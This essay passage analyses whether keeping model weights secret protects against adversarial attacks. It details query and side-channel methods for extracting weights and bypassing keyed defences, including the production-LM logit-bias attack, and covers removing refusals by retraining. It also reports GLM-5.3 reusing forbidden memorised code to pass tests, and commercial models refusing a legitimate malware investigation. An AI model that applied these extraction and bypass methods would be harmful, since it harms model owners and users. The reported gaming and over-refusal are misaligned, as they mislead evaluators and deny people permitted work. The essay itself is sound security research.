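ψ* = argmin E[ L(f(h(x)), y) ]

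where f is the stolen network, h is the new layer and ψ stands for the layer's adjustable constants. The attacker can compute gradients through the whole combination, craft adversarial examples on it as on any surrogate, and send them to the real system. This "bypass" attack reduced the accuracy of the pixel-shuffling version on CIFAR-10 from 96.98% to 0%. Rusu and colleagues don't report a test of the encrypted version.

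Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence, LINAC, which is harder to bypass. For each picture, LINAC trains a small network to reproduce the colour at every position, and passes that network's internal values to the classifier instead of the pixels. A 64-bit key sets the small network's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the pixels. With the right key, the classifier labels 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The best of 100,000 wrong keys they tried gave 57% accuracy.

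LINAC's measured accuracy fell with each new attack, from 82% under transfer attacks from an ordinary network to 37% under the combined attacks from 23 surrogates and 35% under the bypass attack. Rusu and colleagues don't claim that LINAC is robust. The original adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 2018, which has no secret components, keeps 44% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The LINAC tests also assumed an attacker who couldn't query the defended model, so they don't show whether its key would withstand queries.

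Queries did reveal the secret of another keyed defence, AI-Guardian. Its public network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but gives a scrambled label when a secret pattern covers part of the picture. The server adds the pattern to every picture it receives and then unscrambles the label. The creators of AI-Guardian argued that "attackers need to hack the server" to learn the secret. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered it from outside in three steps:

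1. Send a blank picture, then change one pixel at a time. If the scores stay the same, the secret pattern covers that pixel. This takes 785 queries for an MNIST digit.
2. Using only the public network, find which wrong class each class turns into most easily. These pairs reveal how the defence scrambles the labels.
3. Guess the pattern and adjust it by gradient descent until the public network gives the same scores as the server. The answers from step 1 are enough for this.

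Each step worked perfectly on 100 test models. On the official model, the attack lowered robustness from a claimed 98% to 8% by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the queries would have cost less than $2. GPT-4 wrote the attack code from Carlini's instructions.

These failures don't prove that every keyed defence must fail. Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that a model could, in principle, be robust because adversarial examples are too hard to compute, just as a cipher is secure because it is too hard to break. Nobody has yet built an image classifier of that kind. Decrypting a message with the wrong key gives nonsense, but the key in the pixel-shuffling defence only rearranges the picture. The trained network retains enough information about the arrangement for an attacker to learn a substitute key.

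### Failures the owner can see

Closed access can help the owner detect attacks, even if keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent them. An attacker with the weights can test attacks on their own copy and submit only a picture that they know will work, so the owner sees no failed attempts. Without the weights, the attacker has to try inputs on the owner's service, where the owner can record them, look for suspicious patterns and close the account.

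Suppose a service performs as PubDef does on ImageNet and closes an account after one failed attack. The best transfer attack fools PubDef on about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise classify correctly. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need five accounts on average to succeed once, and would leave four failures on record. An attacker with the leaked weights could expect to succeed on the first attempt.

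This works only if the owner can recognise a failed attack. When a malware filter catches a malicious file, its owner knows that somebody tried to get one past it, and the owner of a face-recognition gate can see that it has turned someone away. But when a photo service correctly labels an altered picture of a dog, its owner has no reason to suspect an attack. The owner can only watch for long series of near-identical pictures, which a transfer attacker doesn't send.

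Bans also do little to hinder an attacker if new accounts are easy to get. It is still unknown how much bans would slow a skilled attacker, because the UK AI Security Institute's attack on deployed classifiers used accounts that were exempt from them.

An owner who publishes the weights can still monitor their own service, but attackers can do all their testing elsewhere. If other people run the model on their own machines, the owner doesn't even see the final input and has no account to close.

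## How long do weights stay secret?

Nobody can say how long weights typically stay secret, because owners may not notice a theft and have little reason to announce one. An attacker can obtain the weights, work out some of them from the model's answers, or train an imitation and use it to develop attacks. A full copy of the weights immediately makes every white-box attack possible. Partial extraction and imitation give the attacker less, though an imitation is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed.

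### Leaked files

Weights are a file, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on, so each extra copy makes a leak more likely. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its older models. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, and neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the developer.

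A phone app that runs a model on the phone gives every user a copy of the weights. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) surveyed 46,753 Android apps from the Chinese and US markets and found that 41% of the apps with on-device models left them unprotected. Many of the others had weak protection, such as one encrypted model shared by several apps, and a simple analysis recovered even encrypted models. An ordinary app has to decrypt its model before running it, so the weights pass through the memory of a device the attacker controls. The survey is six years old, so the 41% may no longer hold, but the problem with decryption remains.

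### Models locked inside a chip

An owner can try to avoid that problem with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its memory hidden even from the device's operating system. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from one such environment, Intel's SGX, without reading the protected memory.

Their attack exploits the way standard software computes exponentials, which many networks use to turn a neuron's total into its output. The code takes a different route depending on the size of the number it receives. An attacker with full control of the host machine can pause the program after every instruction and see which areas of memory it uses, which reveals the route. In the simplest case, the attacker varies one input x, keeps the others at zero, and watches for the route to change. At that point the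 neuron's total, wx + b, equals a threshold T that anyone can look up in the source code. Two thresholds give two equations, and subtracting one from the other gives the weight:

w = (T₁ − T₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

Spielman and colleagues recovered every first-layer weight of a network with 11 inputs, with an average error below 1% after about 20 runs per weight. They recovered deeper layers only partially and under specific conditions. The network was tiny, and the attack requires complete control of the host machine, which few attackers have, although a dishonest cloud provider would. Unlike cryptographic libraries, machine-learning libraries mostly aren't checked for this kind of leak.

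Trusted execution environments are also too small and slow to run a whole language model. Several published defences therefore send the heavy matrix multiplications to the device's ordinary graphics chip, with the weights in disguise, and correct the results inside the protected part. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven of these disguises are special cases of one formula:

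W̃ = (W + S + L) · D · Π

W is a matrix of secret weights, and W̃ is what the graphics chip receives. S alters a small share of the entries, L adds a pattern built from a few columns of numbers, D multiplies each column by a constant, and Π shuffles the columns.

None of these steps hides a column's direction. If the owner triples every number in a column and moves the column, its numbers keep the same proportions. The owner usually starts from a public model and trains it further, so each secret column still points in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart, and an attacker can match the two. Some defences change the disguise every few rounds to stop attackers from collecting observations. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, compares four of these disguises to isolate L and subtract it.

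The attacker then fine-tunes the recovered model on a small set of the target's answers, at most 1% the size of the original training set. Over ten combinations of model and task, copies made with Collapse averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, depending on the defence. Copies made from the true weights averaged 91.1%, and black-box copies, made without any of the secret weights, averaged 62.5%.

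These ratios measure how well the stolen copy does its job. Zhou and colleagues made no adversarial examples, so they did not measure how often the copy helps to fool the target. In a separate check on one model, Collapse matched every column correctly and recovered L almost exactly, so the copy's gradients are probably close to the target's. The accuracies come from a single run of each experiment. A new disguise that mixes columns together reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against the unmodified Collapse attack. The keyed image defences also looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them.

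### Guessing the design from the answers

When the weights stay on the owner's servers, an attacker can still learn about them by querying the model. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin et al., 2017) describes a "metamodel", a classifier that takes another model's answers and guesses how that model was built. The researchers first trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits with different designs, training methods and shares of the data, which took 40 days of computing on a graphics card. They then trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these classifiers and tested it on others.

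Given the target's full scores for 100 ordinary digit images, the attack predicted 12 of the target's attributes with an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 34.9% by chance. In 90% of cases, it identified which part of the dataset the owner had used. When the target returned only its top label, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely better than chance, because good classifiers nearly always give the same, correct digit. Specially designed images can reveal more from labels alone. One made digit classifiers output "1" if they contained max-pooling, a common component, and "0" if they didn't, so a single label was enough to detect the component with 94.8% accuracy.

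Oh and colleagues then tested whether such knowledge helps an attacker. They used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five families of architecture, and identified the family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries. Attacks made on surrogates from the guessed family raised the target's error rate to 85.7%, compared with 82.2% for surrogates drawn from all the families and 100% for a white-box attack. Guessing the family therefore closed about a fifth of the gap to the white-box attack. The benefit was 12 percentage points for ResNets and 10 for DenseNets, but the mixed surrogates did better against SqueezeNets, which had only two members in the test.

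An attacker who can make 100 queries may not need the metamodel, because the hybrid attack BASES usually takes only two or three queries to identify which surrogates suit an undefended network. Knowing the target's family is more useful to someone who can submit harmless pictures freely but can't risk a failed attack.

### One layer of a language model

Carlini and several co-authors went further and recovered actual weights from commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of the computation. For a prompt p, the earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, g(p). The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give one score for every token in the vocabulary:

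z = W · g(p)

The model's width, h, is much smaller than its vocabulary. In the smallest LLaMA model, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each list of 32,000 scores depends on only 4,096 numbers. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 independent lists from different prompts, every further list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can find h by counting the independent lists. A standard matrix decomposition of the same lists then gives W, the final layer's weight matrix, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

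No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. An attacker could add the same large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. Writing y for the log-probabilities that came back, each of the four scores relative to R is

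zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one full list this way takes 25,000 queries. OpenAI allowed the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
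| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for layers that Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues say that forbidding customers to combine the bias with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive but wouldn't stop it, because a slower version needs only the bias.

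The stolen layer does little for someone who wants to craft inputs. In the smallest LLaMA model it would hold about 131 million weights, just under 2% of the total. The gradient of a token's score with respect to the input x also depends on all the other layers:

∂zᵢ/∂x = Wᵢ · ∂g/∂x

where Wᵢ is the row of W for token i. The attacker has Wᵢ, in scrambled form, but not ∂g/∂x. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer, and no immediate practical consequences of losing that layer.

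Other methods recover whole networks, but only small ones of a simple type. According to Spielman and colleagues, an early method needs around 100 queries per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights would take 700 billion queries, even if the method worked on language models. For large models, queries have so far revealed the design and the outer layers, but not the weights in between.

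### When an imitation is close enough

An attacker who can't extract the weights can train a copy on the target's answers. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copies that match the target's accuracy on some task and copies that match its output on every possible input. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs only the first kind. Someone who wants a surrogate needs the copy's gradient to point in roughly the right direction, which neither kind of match guarantees.

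The linear dog-and-cat classifier shows how a copy can answer perfectly and still have a poor gradient. Suppose that ordinary pictures differ from one another in only some of the 150,528 possible directions. Split the target's weights into a part u, which lies along those directions, and a part v at right angles to them. Ordinary pictures contain nothing along v, so v never affects the target's answers to them. A copy trained on those answers learns u but has an unrelated part v′ in place of v. If v and v′ have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the angle θ between the two gradients satisfies

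cos θ = ‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

Suppose u makes up a tenth of the target's squared length, so that cos θ is 0.1. The copy then gives the same total as the target for every ordinary picture, but an attack made on the copy under an ℓ2 budget has only 10% of the white-box effect on the target.

That may still be enough. With an ℓ2 budget equal in length to a change of 4/255 to every value, an attack on the picture that starts 200|w| on the "dog" side needs 8.5% of the white-box effect and just succeeds. An attack on a picture 300|w| from the boundary needs 12.7% and fails. A copy is close enough when cos θ exceeds the share of the white-box effect that the attack needs. Adversarial training raises that share.

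To learn v, the attacker has to query the model with pictures that no ordinary customer would send, such as the altered digits on which Papernot and colleagues trained their substitutes. A gradient attack follows the slope of the copy's scores, and that slope can be wrong even when the scores are nearly right on every input. For example, a ripple in the scores only 0.01 high is steep if it repeats over a short enough distance.

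A copy's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will help an attacker, as Papernot and colleagues saw with their traffic-sign substitutes. An attacker who can tolerate some failures can test a copy by using it to make a few adversarial examples and sending them to the target.

Gradients have added little to text attacks on language models, but an attacker can still use an imitation to test prompts in private. If the imitation is good, this leaves fewer failed attempts for the owner to notice. Researchers in 2025 trained imitations of the guardrails on commercial chatbots by observing what those guardrails allowed and blocked. Training an imitation also takes queries, which the owner can watch for.

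### Replacing a leaked model

Weights make a poor secret because they are hard to replace if they leak. Retraining the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights gives a model that mostly fails on the same adversarial examples. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024), Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues looked for a way to make replacements that differ more, without collecting new data or changing the architecture.

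Their method adds "hidden data" to the training set. The owner chooses a class to protect, such as a content filter's "harmless" class, and generates artificial images unrelated to it. The owner alters these images until a network trained on the original data represents them all as nearly the same point, well away from any real class, and then labels them as members of the protected class. Training on them bends the boundary of that class towards the chosen point. Versions of the model trained with different points have different boundaries, so changes that push a picture into the class on one version often fail on another.

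Choosing the points at random gives little protection after several leaks. Ding and colleagues instead trained a pool of 50 models. After each leak, the owner attacks the remaining models using all the leaked versions and deploys the one that resists best. For a simple linear classifier in two dimensions, they proved that two versions can have no adversarial examples in common, but that their method's guarantee weakens as the number of versions grows.

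They tested sequences of eight versions on CIFAR-10, on photographs of skin lesions and on faces. The replacements classified ordinary pictures about as well as the original, with 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 92.1%. Attacks made with a single leaked version transferred to another version 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on skin lesions and 2% on faces, averaged over the sequence. But an attacker who had all seven earlier CIFAR-10 versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. A filter that blocks inputs that appear to have been made with a leaked version reduced this to 22.5%.

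The method therefore gives the owner several replacements rather than an unlimited supply. Ding and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet because training 50 models would have cost too much, and few owners of a large language model could pay to train that many. They may need less, at least against text made with gradients, because strings made on the old weights hardly ever worked after the retraining that *Snare* proposes. A real attacker would have more options than the attackers in Ding and colleagues' tests, who used only leaked versions, with no other surrogates and no queries to the new model.

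Versioning also assumes the owner knows about the leak. Ding and colleagues consider this realistic because companies already monitor their servers for intruders and can trace the damage from a successful attack back to the model. Their argument is less convincing when the model is on a customer's phone, where the owner has no server logs to check, or when the attacker uses the weights sparingly.

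An undetected leak matters more the longer a model stays in service. Suppose the weights have a 5% chance of leaking each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that they have leaked is then 18.5% after four years and 22.6% after five. During the fifth year it passes roughly 19%, above which PubDef, the defence that relies on secret weights, does worse on attacked pictures than adversarial training. An owner who detects a leak and deploys a good replacement can reset that chance to zero.

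## What follows for releasing or withholding safety-critical models?

If attackers succeed nearly as often without a model's weights as with them, the owner seems to gain little by keeping the weights secret. The argument for publishing them goes like this:

1. Attackers without the weights succeed nearly as often as attackers who have them.
2. Publishing the weights therefore makes the model only slightly easier to fool.
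3. Publishing also gives outsiders the means to find faults and help fix them.
4. The repairs are worth more than the lost protection, so publishing makes the model safer.

The claim about repairs comes from open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers signed by multiple companies, extends it to AI, saying that safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models that society relies on. The letter gives no success rates for attacks. These rates matter to the argument because the more often white-box attacks succeed compared with black-box attacks, the more outsiders have to repair.

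### How much would outsiders have to repair?

Write w for the success rate of attackers who have the weights and b for the rate of attackers who don't. Suppose that, after publication, outsiders report enough faults for the owner to eliminate a share r of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Publishing then makes the model harder to fool only if

w(1 − r) < b, which means r > 1 − b/w

r must be at least about 10% for the undefended ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested, 21% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 2018, 52% for Swin-L and 63% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The argument is therefore strongest for models that have hardly any robustness to lose. If an owner has already given up accuracy to harden an ImageNet model, outsiders would have to eliminate more than half of the attacks that still work.

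Outsiders are good at finding faults. Croce and Hein showed that 48 of 49 defended classifiers were less robust than their creators had reported, mostly with attacks that used the weights. Fixing faults is harder, because there is no faulty line of code to correct, and the main remedy, adversarial training, makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The owner can also run AutoAttack without publishing anything, so only the faults the owner would have missed count towards r.

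Repairing a model also doesn't fix copies already in circulation. The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them. An attacker can keep the old version as a surrogate for developing attacks on the repaired one, and most adversarial examples will carry over unless the owner has deliberately made the two versions different.

### Weights help researchers and attackers alike

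A researcher looking for adversarial examples does the same work as an attacker. If having the weights adds little to an attacker's success, it also adds little to the researcher's search, and queries would reveal most of the same failures. If the weights reveal many failures that queries miss, attackers can exploit those failures. Anyone who argues for publishing weights because they help attackers only slightly has to explain why they would help researchers more.

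One possible explanation is that researchers can use the weights not only to craft inputs but also to study how a model arrives at its answers, or to retrain it to see what it can do. Another is that openness attracts more people whose reports lead to repairs, as in Park and Park's game between good and bad hackers. Neither explanation depends on the size of the gap.

### What success rates leave out

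Two attackers can have the same success rate but face very different costs and risks. The UK AI Security Institute had to send Anthropic's classifier 660,000 queries, which an attacker with the weights could have run in private.

Publishing a model also exposes other people's models, because it gives attackers a new surrogate. Hardened surrogates, including a smaller model from the same team, raised the success rate of the hybrid attack BASES on Swin-L from about 1% to 13%. A company that publishes a small model and keeps a larger related model secret therefore puts its own product at risk. When others build on a published model, their retrained versions are also at risk, even if they keep them secret, because attackers have the starting weights. Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks did transfer between models with the same starting weights.

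Releasing another surrogate matters more when few similar models are already public. Attackers can choose from dozens of ImageNet classifiers, so one more makes little difference. But the first public model for a specialised task, such as a bank's fraud detector, could help attackers against every other bank's detector. The danger seems smaller so far for large language models, at least for text, since Hofer and colleagues found that injections made on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5.

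### Cars and clinics

Nobody has measured how much having the weights helps an attacker fool the perception models in commercial cars. Wang and colleagues' stickers rarely fooled the cars they tested, so their results don't support the claim that attackers do nearly as well without the weights.

Having the weights would probably help an attacker a good deal, because a sticker meant to hide a sign must fool the model several times in a row as the car approaches. With the weights, the attacker could simulate the approach at many distances and angles and print only a sticker that works at all of them. The same sticker might then work on every car with that version of the model until the manufacturer updated it.

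Most failures of a safety-critical model involve no attacker. Glare, mud on a sign or a rare disease in a scan can mislead it, and keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent these errors. Outsiders can look for many of them by testing the model on more images, which requires query access but not the weights.

In medicine, the attacker may be someone who is allowed to use the model, such as a clinic that bills for treatments its scans appear to justify. Its staff could submit altered versions of a scan without looking suspicious, so keeping the weights secret would protect a medical model less than it protects a model in a car. There is little evidence on medical models. Ding and colleagues attacked skin lesion classifiers, but only with leaked versions of the same model.

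A car carries its model on board, so a determined attacker may be able to extract the weights. The manufacturer should therefore prefer a defence that still works after a leak, such as adversarial training, and have a test laboratory measure the model's white-box robustness. This requires sharing the weights with the laboratory, but not publishing them. Publishing them could help other outsiders find faults the laboratory missed, but it would also let attackers test attacks in private.

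### Filters and detectors

Rehearsal matters even more for a filter, because the attacker needs only one input to get through.

Suppose an upload filter were as robust as Swin-L and any mistake let a forbidden picture through. An attacker with the weights succeeds on 26% of pictures, so they would try about four in private on average, submit the one that works and leave no failures on record. Without the weights, the best single attack succeeds on 12.6% of pictures, so the attacker would submit about eight on average, and the filter would catch about seven of them. Keeping the weights secret would only roughly halve the success rate, but it would also give the owner about seven chances to notice the attacker.

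The case for secrecy is therefore clearest for a filter that runs on the owner's server. That case doesn't apply to a malware filter that runs on customers' computers, or to a deepfake detector that newspapers want to run themselves, because every user gets a copy on which to test attacks.

Keeping a filter secret also hides its mistakes from the people it affects. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face turned to American commercial models to investigate. The journalist Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* adds that the safeguards had mistaken the investigation for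 an attack.

Such mistakes are hard to trace for outsiders who can only query a service. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it. A refusal may come from either. The owner can solve this by giving the auditor separate access to the filter, without publishing it.

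### When robustness no longer decides the matter

A general-purpose language model may be able to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them, or help with dangerous biology. Jailbreak tests measure how well its refusals withstand crafted inputs. Someone who has the weights doesn't need such inputs, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing and then ask it directly.

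Retraining of this kind can leave the model's abilities largely intact. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic weakened an open-weight model's refusals and that the model could still perform most of its normal tasks. People who lack the skill to retrain a model may not need to, since modified versions of many open-weight models already circulate.

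The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also concluded that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist adversarial prompts. CAISI was assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which appeared to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

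The white-box/black-box gap therefore doesn't matter for this kind of misuse. Even a model that no prompt could jailbreak would offer no protection once its weights were public. The decision to publish depends on how much harm the model's abilities could do, whether attackers or defenders gain more from them, and how soon others will have similar models.

(Robustness still matters to people who use an open-weight model honestly. A company whose agent reads email wants it to resist prompt injection, and the company has no reason to remove that protection.)

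### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies argued publicly over these questions in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures against such models, including sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of stealing American research.

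Microsoft and more than 70 other organisations published their letter on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones. Much of the letter concerns competition and cost, but it also covers safety. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" and say that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because open release lets more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

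Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

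Amodei doubted the signatories' claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that giving everyone a capability helps defenders more than attackers. He gave an example from biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

The comparison with open-source software supports Amodei's position on safeguards. People who run a web server want the latest security patch, so once outsiders find and fix a fault, it soon disappears from most servers. But someone who wants a model's help with a crime has no reason to install a better safeguard. Outsiders can still improve protections for honest users, as most open-source security work does.

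The answer to the question about attackers and defenders depends on the field. Hugging Face's investigation supports the signatories, since its staff needed a model that wouldn't refuse. Software defenders can also run a model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds before an attacker finds them. Nobody can fix the human immune system that way, so a judgement about cyberattacks doesn't apply to biology.

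Apart from these points, the two sides mainly disagree about when evidence is needed. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm is reasonable when a company can withdraw a faulty product, but it is much riskier with released weights, which nobody can recall.

### GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3, its next open-weight model, to find software vulnerabilities. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said he knew of no earlier case of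 a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the released model for Anthropic. They found that it could build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

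The comparison of safeguards covers more than the two companies' models, because Anthropic also guards Claude with separate classifiers. Someone who stole Claude's weights would not get those classifiers and could retrain the model like any other. The test therefore shows that a guarded service is harder to misuse than a downloaded model, but not how well Claude would resist misuse if Anthropic published its weights.

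The findings about capability don't depend on safeguards. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, did so in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test of Z.ai's model by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once and refused none, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from the earlier GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber or dual-use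 biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

Open-weight models differ greatly in ability, however. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, and that it failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. So the model that set off the dispute lacked an ability that an open-weight model released a few weeks later had. Testing each model before release could have revealed this difference, which a ban on open weights would have ignored.

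### How much time does withholding buy?

Keeping one model secret doesn't stop another developer from publishing a similar one. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

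A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights became public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The delay helped only to the extent that software companies fixed the flaws and their customers installed the fixes in time, and the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure how often that happened.

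The same head start of four to seven months would help less in biology, where a defence may take years to develop. Secrecy would have to last much longer, which would require every capable developer to withhold similar models. Amodei accepts this when he writes that testing would have to be global and include China.

### What each side sells

The main companies on both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than a handful of AI services would. Microsoft sells access to closed models and hosts open ones. The State of AI, a commentary site, makes these points and adds that signatories such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are nonprofits with no commercial stake.

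Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free or cheap rivals threaten that business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that Anthropic published its criticism of GLM-5.3 while considering a stock-market listing. Amodei opposed the ban that would have protected his company most directly, but the mandatory tests he supports could still favour closed models, because a realistic test would require only open-weight models to stay safe after retraining.

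OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and publishes some open-weight ones. Fortune (2026) quotes its president, Greg Brockman, telling journalists in July that "having more models is a good thing". On 17 August he warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would significantly accelerate threats, and linked to the launch page of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two statements are compatible if he objects only to particular abilities, but both also suit his company. Z.ai charges for access to its hosted models, and publishing the weights helps it win users from American rivals.

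These interests are a reason to give more weight to tests by organisations without a model to sell, such as CAISI, AISI and SaferAI. Their findings support Anthropic's claims that open-weight models are catching up and that these models' safeguards don't survive release. The findings don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### What auditors can do with the weights

Regulators and customers need a way to check a model before anyone decides whether to publish it. Casper and colleagues argue that querying the model isn't enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss jailbreaks, rare failures and hidden triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

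An auditor who has the weights can run gradient attacks, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to look for abilities it doesn't normally show. Retraining is the most important test for a general-purpose model whose developer plans to publish it, because some users will retrain it too. If the retrained model gives dangerous help, the original model's refusals are not evidence that the release is safe, even if it refused every dangerous request.

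Casper and colleagues also say that white-box attacks are more effective and efficient. This is well supported for image classifiers, but later evidence weakens it for text attacks on language models. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded about half as often as a black-box search. The case for giving auditors a language model's weights currently rests more on letting them retrain the model and study its internal workings than on stronger attacks.

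Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 show how answers alone can mislead. The researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Transcripts showed that in roughly 80% of the successful runs, the model had used code reconstructed from memory, though sometimes only to support a finding it had already made. In separate tests, the researchers forbade the model to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, which an auditor who scored only the answers would have counted as successes.

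*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for weaker access because queries test the system as it behaves in practice, work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when an auditor needs more. Two likely cases are retraining tests before publication and audits where the auditor can't otherwise separate a model from its filters.

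### Between closed and open

None of these tests requires a developer to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor works through an interface to the owner's servers and can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights. Developers can add safeguards that other audited industries already use, such as secure research rooms and legal agreements. The table compares these arrangements with several kinds of release.

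| Arrangement | What chosen testers can do | What everyone else gets | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Query the model | The same | Yes |
| Trusted access | Query a version with fewer restrictions | Queries to the restricted version | Yes |
| De facto white-box access | Compute gradients, study the model's internal workings and retrain it, without copying it | No more than before | Yes |
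| Weights for vetted testers | Anything, on their own machines | Nothing more, unless a copy leaks | Only if every tester deletes the copy |
| Delayed publication | Test the model early | The weights, after the delay | Only before publication |
| Immediate publication | Anything | The weights | No |

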